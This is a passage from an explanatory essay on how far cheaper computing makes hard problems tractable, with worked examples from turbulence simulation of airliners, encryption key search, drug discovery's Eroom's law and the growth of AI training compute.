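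If computing stopped getting cheaper, developers could probably keep improving AI forecasts for years using the existing archive. A more detailed archive would need a more detailed physics model, which takes about eight times as much computing each time the width of the boxes is halved. Forecasters may need the extra detail less than they once thought. DeepMind's hurricane model uses boxes 28 kilometres wide, and a smaller version does well at 111 kilometres, although nobody yet understands how such coarse data can be enough.

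## Simulating an airliner and searching for an encryption key

Extra computing can extend daily weather forecasts only so far because the atmosphere is chaotic. Many engineering problems don't have this limit. Engineers know which equations to solve, and the only difficulty is that the calculation takes too long. The tractability claim is therefore most likely to hold for these problems.

For a calculation of fixed size, the claim comes down to arithmetic. Suppose the calculation needs R times as much computing as anyone can afford today, and affordable computing power doubles every T years. Then people will be able to afford it after

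waiting time = T × log₂ R

At Moore's pace, the wait is finite for any R. A calculation that is a million times too large needs 20 doublings, or 40 years, and one that is a trillion times too large needs 40 doublings, or 80 years.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Kurzweil (2001) used this kind of arithmetic to predict when computers would match the brain. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049. That increase would take 33 doublings in 26 years, or about one every nine months. Kurzweil thought Moore's Law itself would end by 2019, but expected other technologies, such as three-dimensional circuits, to continue the growth.

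Kurzweil pointed out that even if the estimate of the brain's capacity was wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would move by only a few years. This is true when computing power doubles quickly. A hundredfold error moves the dates by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, but by 40 years if it doubles every six years.

Kurzweil did not make the full tractability claim, at least for human-level intelligence. The essay calls enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", because software matters too.

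### When it pays to wait

If faster computers are coming, it can make sense to delay a long calculation. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona worked out when, in a half-joking paper called *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Suppose a job would take N years on today's computer. Someone who waits s years and then spends the same money on a new computer will finish after

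finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/T)

The best time to start is when a new computer would need T / ln 2, or about 1.44T, to finish the job, where T is the time computing power takes to double. If today's computer needs less than that, it is best to start at once. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, which puts the threshold at 26 months. If a job would take 41 months on today's computer, it is best to wait a year and then use a new computer, which finishes the job three months earlier than starting immediately.

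The same formula gives the best plan for a job that would take a thousand years today:

| Doubling time | Shortest job worth delaying | Best wait for the 1,000-year job | Job finished after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 2.2 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 6 years | 8.7 years | 41 years | 50 years |
| 10 years | 14.4 years | 61 years | 76 years |

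The formula assumes that researchers buy one computer and keep it. If they can save their partial results and move them to a newer machine, starting early costs money but doesn't delay the result.

Waiting also depends on the doublings continuing. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to computer simulation that makes a similar calculation, warns that Moore's Law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail. Suppose a researcher plans to wait 17 years before starting the thousand-year job, but computers stop improving after ten. They are then only 32 times as fast, so the job still takes 31 years.

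### Why turbulence takes so much computing

The flow of air around an airliner is a good test, because physicists have known the equations since the 19th century. The difficulty is turbulence. Close to the aircraft's surface and in its wake, the air breaks up into eddies. Large eddies break into smaller and smaller ones until the air's internal friction turns the motion of the smallest into heat.

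How small the eddies get depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = speed × length / viscosity

Here viscosity measures the air's internal friction relative to its density. When the Reynolds number is high, friction matters only at very small scales, so the eddies span a wider range of sizes. The Reynolds number for an airliner's wing is about 70 million.

A direct numerical simulation calculates every eddy. It divides the air into a grid fine enough for the smallest ones and solves the equations at each point, without any simplified formula for turbulence. In the standard theory, the smallest eddies are smaller than the largest by a factor of Re^(3/4), so the grid needs that many points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total. As in weather models, a finer grid also needs shorter time steps, and their number grows as Re^(3/4). Multiplying the two gives

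cost ∝ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

*Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) uses the same cube rule. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) gives an exponent of 2.91, close to the cube rule's 3, for the turbulent layer along a flat plate.

Under the cube rule, doubling the computing power multiplies the Reynolds number that engineers can simulate by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. A Reynolds number ten times higher needs a thousand times the computing power, which is ten doublings, or 20 years at Moore's pace of one doubling every two years.

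Direct simulation has still made impressive progress. The first one, in 1972, followed turbulence in a box with 32 points along each side, or 32,768 in all. Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology have now used 35 trillion points, or about 32,768 along each side, on the Frontier supercomputer, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026). The total number of points has doubled 30 times in roughly half a century, although the simulation is still of turbulence in a box with no aircraft in it.

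### When could a computer simulate a whole airliner?

In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), Philippe Spalart, then at Boeing, estimated when several methods of simulating turbulence would become practical. He estimated that a direct simulation of an airliner would need about 10¹⁶ grid points and 50 million time steps. It would become possible around 2080 as a "Grand Challenge", a showpiece for the largest computers, and everyday use in industry would come later.

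Spalart assumed that computing power grows fivefold every five years, or doubles every 2.15 years. The direct simulation needs about 500 billion times as much computing as a very expensive simulation did in 2000. That is 39 doublings, or 84 years from 2000, which roughly agrees with 2080.

Supercomputers have since improved much faster than Spalart's rule predicts. Yeung (2021), in *Extreme Events and Extreme Computing*, described a trillion operations a second as extreme in 2001 and expected a million times that speed in 2022. The rule predicts only about an 860-fold increase over those 21 years. Part of the difference comes from larger machines that use more chips and more power.

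Spalart's figures imply about 1,000 operations per point per time step, so the full simulation would take roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Frontier can do at least 10¹⁸ a second, but Yeung notes that most programs get only a small fraction of a supercomputer's theoretical speed. At 5% of that speed, Frontier would need about 320 years. To finish in a month, it would have to be about 3,800 times faster, which is 12 doublings.

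On Spalart's original schedule, 25 doublings remain between 2026 and 2080. The date depends on which count is right, but even more on how fast the doublings come:

| Doubling time from 2026 | With 12 doublings left | With 25 doublings left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2050 | 2076 |
| 6 years | 2098 | 2176 |
| 10 years | 2146 | 2276 |

The shorter count is probably better because it starts from a real machine, but the number of grid points is very uncertain. Slides by Spalart (2012) repeat the date of 2080 but put the number of points for a Boeing wing at 10²⁰, which is 10,000 times higher. That would add about 13.3 doublings, or 27 years if computing power doubles every two years and 133 years if it doubles every ten.

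Memory is another limit. The largest published flow simulation has just over 100 trillion points, a hundredth of Spalart's lower estimate. Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, used it to study how the exhaust plumes of a rocket's engines interact and heat its base. As well as a large computer, they needed a better method, which smooths out shock waves in a way that saves memory and ran four times as fast as a well-optimised standard method. The simulation isn't direct in Spalart's sense, because its grid is too coarse for the smallest eddies.

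### How engineers design aircraft anyway

Engineers have designed airliners with computers for decades by calculating only some of the eddies, or none. Spalart's table shows how much this saves:

| Method | What it calculates | Grid points | Time steps | Possible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds-averaged | only the average flow | 10 million | 1,000 | 1990 |
| Detached-eddy | large eddies away from the surface | 100 million | 10,000 | 2000 |
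| Large-eddy | large eddies everywhere | 300 billion | 5 million | 2045 |
| Direct | every eddy | 10¹⁶ | 50 million | 2080 |

The methods that need less computation replace the eddies they don't simulate with formulas that researchers have fitted to experiments. These methods work well when the air follows the surface of the wing, as it does when an airliner is cruising, but are much less reliable when the flow separates from it, as in a stall.

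Spalart illustrates this with air flowing past a cylinder. The measured drag coefficient was about 1.2. A steady averaged calculation gave 0.9, and an unsteady averaged one in two dimensions gave 1.7. Detached-eddy simulation gave 1.05 on a coarse grid and 1.32 on a finer one. Both were closer to the measured value than the averaged results, but the finer grid reduced the error only from 0.15 to 0.12.

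*CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014) set out for NASA what computational fluid dynamics (CFD), or flow simulation, would need by 2030. According to *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD* (Spalart and Strelets, 2019), the study's roadmap included better averaged models by 2018 and, by 2020, combined averaged and large-eddy simulations of aircraft with their flaps out, at the Reynolds number of real flight. Spalart and Strelets thought simulations already handled cruising fairly well, but listed landing gear, stall and flight with the flaps out among the hard cases.

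Large-eddy simulation of aircraft became practical before 2045 because engineers found that they could use a formula for the thin layer of air next to the surface, where the eddies are smallest, and calculate the large eddies everywhere else. Yang and Griffin estimate that the computation needed for this wall-modelled version grows only as Re^1.14, so each doubling of computing power raises the Reynolds number engineers can simulate by 84% instead of 26%. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost*, Goc, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2021) reported getting results in about a day, partly because they had adapted their algorithms to graphics processors.

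By 2026 engineers could run such simulations in bulk. Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) published 1,800 of them in *HiLiftAeroML*, covering 180 settings of an airliner's flaps and slats (movable parts on the back and front edges of the wing) at ten angles to the oncoming air. Each used 300 to 500 million grid cells, hundreds of times fewer than Spalart had expected. The simulations predicted lift, drag and the tendency to pitch reasonably well when tested against wind-tunnel measurements at three angles.

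These simulations used a Reynolds number of 1.6 million, which is typical of a wind tunnel and about 44 times lower than in flight. By Yang and Griffin's exponents, reaching flight conditions would take about 75 times as much computation for a wall-modelled simulation and 60,000 times as much for a direct one. Those increases are about 6 and 16 doublings of computing power, so wall modelling saves about 20 years even if computing power doubles every two years.

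Ashton and colleagues also trained AI models to predict the results without running the simulation. For flap settings that were not in the training data, the better model's predicted surface pressures were off by about 5%. But when they trained it only on small angles and tested it on large ones, where the flow often separates, the error rose to 49%. So the AI models reduce the computing needed to explore designs similar to ones engineers have already simulated, but engineers still need a simulation or a wind tunnel for the hardest conditions.

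Even a direct simulation of the whole aircraft might not predict where smooth flow becomes turbulent. That point can depend on vibrations and tiny flaws in the surface, which Spalart notes are missing from an aircraft's design files. Designers also need many simulations. Running Ashton and colleagues' 1,800 cases as direct simulations in the time needed for one would take 11 more doublings of computing power.

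### One more bit doubles the work

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of bits. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so doubling computing power lets the attacker search keys exactly one bit longer in the same time, just as it allows one more yes-or-no decision in optimisation.

Suppose a machine tries 10¹⁸ keys a second. Frontier could not manage this, because testing a single key takes many operations. The machine tries about 2⁸⁵ keys in a year, so trying every 128-bit key in a year takes 43 more doublings:

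| Key length | Possible keys | Doublings needed | Wait if power doubles every 2 years | Every 6 years | Every 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 43 | 87 years | 260 years | 430 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 171 | 340 years | 1,030 years | 1,710 years |

At Moore's pace, even the 256-bit search would become affordable in about the year 2370. But the search also needs energy, and there isn't enough. If testing a key erases just one bit, the Landauer limit (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature) sets the minimum:

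1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years. The Sun will shine for only about 10¹⁰ years in total. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would cut the energy about a hundredfold, but the search would still need the Sun's output for about 3 × 10²⁰ years. A computer that erased no information would escape the limit, but nobody knows how to build one for such a search.

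The Landauer minimum for a 128-bit key is only about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly 1% of the electricity the world uses in a year. But at a thousand simple operations per key, even the best conventional chip that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible would need about 7 × 10²⁵ joules for the search, which is as much energy of all kinds as humanity uses in around 120,000 years. A 128-bit key therefore looks safe from this kind of search on conventional chips.

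A longer key also adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. AES, the most widely used cipher, mixes the message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key therefore takes the user 40% more work and makes the attacker's search 2¹²⁸ times as long.

### Breaking codes with better methods

All of this assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. A mathematical shortcut can speed up the search more than decades of improvements in computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

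That is 26 doublings, or 52 years of Moore's Law. Finding the speedup took about 60 hours and $100,000. If each step takes a billionth of a second, the attack now takes less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. But the work still grows exponentially with key size, so longer HAWK keys remain out of reach, and doubling the key size restores the original security.

The same model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, or about 8 to 10 doublings. The attack breaks only 7 of the 10 rounds and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses, so it is not a practical threat. By contrast, researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a new encryption standard, in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic.

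In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in cryptography now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics rather than the code. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot yet work out how many doublings of computing power the flaws are equivalent to. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers use different mathematics and are not affected.

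Cheaper computing helped to find these shortcuts by making the AI models possible, but that is a weaker claim than the tractability claim. Faster computers speed up the search for a better method, but one may not exist. After a quarter of a century of trying, nobody has found a practical shortcut for the full AES cipher or proved that there isn't one.

### How cost grows with size

How much a doubling helps depends on how quickly the cost grows as the problem gets bigger. If n measures the size of the problem, 20 doublings, or 40 years at Moore's pace, have very different effects:

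| Cost grows as | Example of n | One doubling | 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n | entries in a table to add up | n doubles | n is a million times larger |
| n^1.14 | Reynolds number, wall-modelled simulation | n rises by 84% | n is 190,000 times larger |
| n³ | Reynolds number, direct simulation | n rises by 26% | n is 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | bits in a key | n rises by 1 | n rises by 20 |

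The tractability claim is strongest in the first two rows. It still holds in the third if people are patient and the goal stays the same, and refining a weather forecast's grid takes a similar amount of computing. In the last row, it holds only for problems that are already almost within reach. In all four rows, the claim applies only if computing is the obstacle, which is often untrue outside simulation and code-breaking. A new drug, for example, has to go through years of trials.

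The arithmetic at the start of this section is correct for every fixed calculation, including the search for a 256-bit key, but it doesn't address whether enough doublings will occur. Conventional chips can become perhaps 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, which is fewer than eight doublings. After that, more computing takes proportionally more energy.

The airliner simulation could probably fit within this limit. Frontier draws about 20 megawatts, so running it for 320 years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $5.6 billion in electricity. With chips 200 times as efficient, it would cost about $28 million, a plausible price for a high-profile scientific demonstration. But if the simulation needs 10²⁰ grid points instead of 10¹⁶, the electricity would cost $280 billion even on those chips.

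## Drug discovery since 1950

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold, even though many of the tools for discovering drugs improved about as fast as computer chips. Engineers who want to simulate an airliner or break a cipher know which calculation they need and lack only the computing power. Drug researchers, by contrast, often don't know what drives a disease or what would stop it, and they can only be sure that a drug works by giving it to patients and waiting.

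### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, who analysed drug companies for investors, and three colleagues called this decline Eroom's law, after Moore's name spelled backwards, in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012). They divided the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the drug and biotechnology industries' spending on research and development, adjusted for inflation. The result halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. By 2010 the average research cost of each new drug was $2.17 billion, including the cost of failed drugs, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

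Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010. Almost all of the decline in productivity therefore came from higher spending, which must have grown by about 8% a year on top of inflation. Research effort in chips doubled nearly as fast, about every ten years, but it produced exponential growth in density, while drug companies got roughly the same number of new drugs each year.

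The measure is crude. It counts a drug that transforms the treatment of a disease the same as one that barely improves on its predecessor, and approval required less evidence in 1960 than it does now. Each year's approvals also result from research done years earlier, although a constant delay hardly affects the halving time if spending grows steadily. These problems could change the size of the decline, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 100.

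The tools of drug discovery improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings, which would take 60 years at the Moore's Law rate of one doubling every two years.

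In 2012, Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes for the decline. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new drug has to compete with all the good old ones, most of which are now cheap. Generics, which are unbranded copies of drugs whose patents have expired, made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. This competition pushes research towards diseases that nobody has managed to treat well.

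They also blamed increasingly cautious regulators. The United States tightened its rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and has rarely loosened them since. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that he would now rename this cause, because regulators reflect what society expects and few people would want patients treated as they were in 1950. Their third cause was a habit of answering every problem with more money and staff, which high profits made affordable.

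The fourth was too much faith in brute force, meaning the use of molecular biology and automated screening to test huge numbers of compounds. Only this one concerns the tools themselves. The other three would have made drugs more expensive to develop even if the tools worked perfectly, so Eroom's law alone doesn't show that cheaper screening and computing were useless. Without them, productivity might have fallen further.

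### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley looked for a reason why such large improvements in the tools could have done so little. A simplified version of their model shows the main idea. Suppose each compound has a true quality, meaning how well it would work in patients, and a score on a laboratory test, such as its effect on diseased mice. Both follow a bell curve, and both are in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. It is 1 if the test ranks compounds perfectly and 0 if it gives no useful information. If a company tests N compounds and picks the one with the best score, then on average

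true quality of the chosen compound = ρ × best score among N compounds

The best score rises very slowly with N. It averages 3.2 for a thousand compounds, 3.9 for ten thousand and 4.9 for a million. Multiplying by ρ gives the average true quality of the company's choice:

| Correlation (ρ) | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 1,000,000 compounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
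| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 3.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

Raising a poor test's correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many compounds, which is about ten doublings. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many. For a test that is already very good, testing ten times as many compounds helps more than another 0.1 of correlation. Testing more compounds is therefore most useful to companies that already have a good test.

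The full model simulates compounds passing through a series of tests and calculates how many of the survivors would win approval. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, a gain of 0.1 in correlation outweighed a tenfold increase in the number of compounds, and sometimes a hundredfold one. In one example, each of four tests passes the top tenth of compounds, and a tenth of all compounds are good enough for patients. With correlations of 0.9, a company has to screen 22 compounds for each good one it finds, and 91% of those that pass all four tests are good. With correlations of 0.3, it has to screen 739, and 48% of those that pass are good.

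They suggest that the average quality of the tests has fallen because good tests led to effective drugs and then were no longer needed. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so companies found drugs that worked. Once the patents expired, there was little money in looking for more. Research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory models are poor. In the 1950s some researchers tested drugs on patients almost from the start. They could try few compounds and often exposed people to unacceptable risks, but the results showed directly how people responded.

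This explanation fits the history well, but it is hard to test. To measure how well a laboratory test's results correlate with results in patients, researchers would have to give patients a large number of compounds, including many the test had rejected. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that estimates will be educated guesses at best. Their calculations show that a modest fall in predictive validity could cancel out decades of faster screening, but they don't show how much of the decline such a fall caused.

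### The recovery since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) described a modest upturn, although Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. Even flat productivity is a large improvement on the old trend, which would have cut it by another factor of 3.2 between 2010 and 2025.

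The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*. The average of about 48 a year is roughly twice the annual number before 2010.

Genetics probably explains part of the recovery. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model with the same fault, which gives them a test with high predictive validity. Cheap sequencing made this much easier, so exponential progress in a tool did eventually help. But it has helped much less with common diseases, where no single gene has a large effect.

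Many of the new drugs also treat fewer people. Half of the 46 approved in 2025 had orphan status, a designation for rare-disease drugs, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, so a count of approvals overstates the gain for public health.

Easier approval may also have contributed. In 2025, 33 of the 46 drugs used at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review, according to Laafon's *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2025*. That figure doesn't show how many of the drugs would have failed or arrived later without the programmes.

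### Ten years of trials

Companies test drugs on people in three main phases. Phase 1 usually checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. The median time for all clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, an American company that runs trials and collects data on them. It was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Slow patient recruitment, longer trials and longer gaps between trials contributed to the increase.

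According to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*, the AI drug company Insilico Medicine says its projects take 12 to 18 months to find a compound worth developing, compared with the traditional 2.5 to 4 years. If the search takes three years and clinical development takes ten, trials and approval account for 77% of the total, leaving out the animal safety tests in between. Amdahl's law then applies much as it does to a multicore processor. Even if the search took no time, the whole process would be only 13/10 = 1.3 times as fast.

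Finding drugs faster also saves little if they then fail in trials. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only around 12% of the drugs that enter them, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. That share has changed little in decades. Raising it to 24% would double the number of approved drugs from the same number of trials, so the best case for AI is that it could help choose better drugs to test.

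### Drugs designed with AI

AI-designed drugs have done well in Phase 1. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had completed it by the end of 2023 were successful. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75% success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. Heffernan cites a count from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials by March 2026.

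| Group of drugs | Success in Phase 1 | Success in Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-designed, to the end of 2023 | 88% | about 40% |
| AI-enabled, small companies | 75% | about the same as similar companies |
| AI-enabled, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| Whole industry | 52% | 29% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the earliest group of AI drugs roughly a 35% chance of getting through both phases, and the largest group roughly 15%, the same as the whole industry. In the largest group, AI seems to have moved failures from Phase 1 to Phase 2, where they cost more. Roland's figures are more encouraging, since the small companies kept their advantage from Phase 1 without doing worse in Phase 2. It is still unclear whether AI improves a drug's chances of getting through both phases, because the counts define success and AI drugs differently and few of the drugs have finished Phase 2.

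The difference between the phases makes sense because Phase 1 mainly depends on the molecule, such as whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase 2 depends on whether acting on a particular protein helps against the disease, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains. AlphaFold can predict the protein's shape, but the shape does not show whether acting on the protein helps. Some of the Phase 1 advantage may also come from choosing easier projects. Most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

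Insilico's rentosertib is the most promising exception, because AI chose both the protein it targets and the molecule. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short, and mainly tested safety. A Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main results in late 2029. Computing power would grow almost threefold in that time at Moore's pace, but faster computers would not shorten the time needed to see whether the drug works in patients.

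Whether the FDA has approved an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists none as of October 2026. It lists zasocitinib, due for a decision in early 2027, as the closest, although the drug's discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. In September 2026, the FDA approved the cancer drug lirafugratinib, which came from a similar mix of computation and experiment.

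Some companies now use AI to predict trial results, which is much closer to the main bottleneck. KSL reports that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results were known, and got five of the first six right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence. But if such forecasts keep succeeding, companies could avoid many expensive failures, which could help far more than designing molecules faster.

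Scannell is enthusiastic about AI companies that start with good data from human patients, but he expects AI trained on poor laboratory models to produce wrong answers faster. Better data are slow to collect, and companies have little reason to pay for them. If one firm uses an expensive new laboratory model to find a promising protein, its competitors can target the same protein as soon as the first trial results come out.

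### More computing or more biology

Drug discovery is a strong counterexample to the tractability claim. Thirty doublings in the speed of sequencing helped mainly with diseases caused by a single gene, and faster computers can't make a ten-year trial finish in one year. Computing could eventually replace some trials if researchers learned to simulate a patient accurately, but they would first need to learn much more about how the body works, which requires experiments, many of them on people.

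Drug discovery also counts against the claim that engineering progress slows when transistors stop shrinking. Drug productivity fell throughout the best decades of Moore's Law and stopped falling around the time transistors stopped getting much cheaper. The timing is probably a coincidence, but it shows that other things matter more than cheaper computing. If computing stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, drug companies could still improve their laboratory models, recruit patients faster and stop hopeless projects earlier. AI companies that need ever larger models would be affected first. But investment in AI drug discovery was $8.4 billion in 2025, only 6% of what the industry spends on human trials each year.

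## AI training since 2012

AI companies look far more exposed to the loss of cheaper computing than drug companies, which would still have plenty of other things to improve. The current era of AI began in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that ran on two graphics processors, won a contest for recognising objects in photographs. The amount of computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. Over the 14 years since AlexNet, that rate compounds to about a billionfold, or 30 doublings, compared with seven under Moore's Law.

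Companies pay for this growth because larger training runs produce better models in a fairly predictable way. In 2020 OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, follows a power law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, as Sarah Constantin explained in Asterisk magazine in 2023. Doubling the computing lowers it by only 3.4%. As in chess and weather forecasting, steady improvement takes exponentially more computing.

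The best-known case for the importance of cheap computing is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing, such as search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. He credited Moore's Law, or more exactly the falling cost of computation. That is probably right for the period as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or almost 40-billion-fold in total. But since 2012, falling costs have supplied only about a quarter of the doublings in training compute.

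### More chips, running for longer

Training compute is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

Epoch AI estimated the growth of three of the factors that determine training compute, for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. The share of a chip's top speed that developers achieve may also have risen, by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

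These numbers don't show how much of the growth came from money, because chips have also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the latest rates. Training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 shows that spending per day of training has grown 2.5-fold a year.

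| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per day of training | 2.5 | 55% |
| Training time | 1.4 | 20% |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49 | 24% |
| All three together | 5.2 | |

The total is close to the measured 5, although the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023. Spending has also accelerated. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

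Training time can't grow for much longer, because it is sometimes better to delay a long calculation and wait for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold. Together, these gains multiply what a company can do with a dollar by 4.05 each year, doubling it about every six months. By the formula of Gottbrath and colleagues, the longest run worth starting is 1.44 times the doubling time, or 8.6 months.

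On current trends, the longest training runs will reach this limit in about 2027. Growth in training compute could then slow even if transistors kept shrinking on schedule, unless companies bought chips faster. If chips stopped improving, developers would have less reason to wait for better ones, but the limit would rise only to about 11 months.

### Why a dollar buys more computing

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI divided the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. This ratio rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The estimate covers only three years, and price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

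A longer comparison gives the same rate, however. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast. It therefore provides 37 times as much performance per dollar, which over nine years is also an increase of 49% a year.

These speeds exclude the gains from using shorter numbers. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits, and AI models work well with imprecise numbers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't count as an improvement. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) counts only 32-bit operations, although developers now train with shorter numbers. Both measures therefore understate what developers have gained. But this source of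 progress is running out, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would reduce each number to a single bit.

The other sources are easiest to separate by comparing two chips, Ampere and Blackwell. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives their speeds for 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia gives their transistor counts and areas.

| | Ampere (2020) | Blackwell (2024) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
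| 16-bit operations per second | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.3 |
| Transistors per mm² | 65 million | 130 million | 2.0 |
| Area of silicon | 826 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 1.9 |
| Operations per second per transistor | 5,600 | 12,000 | 2.2 |

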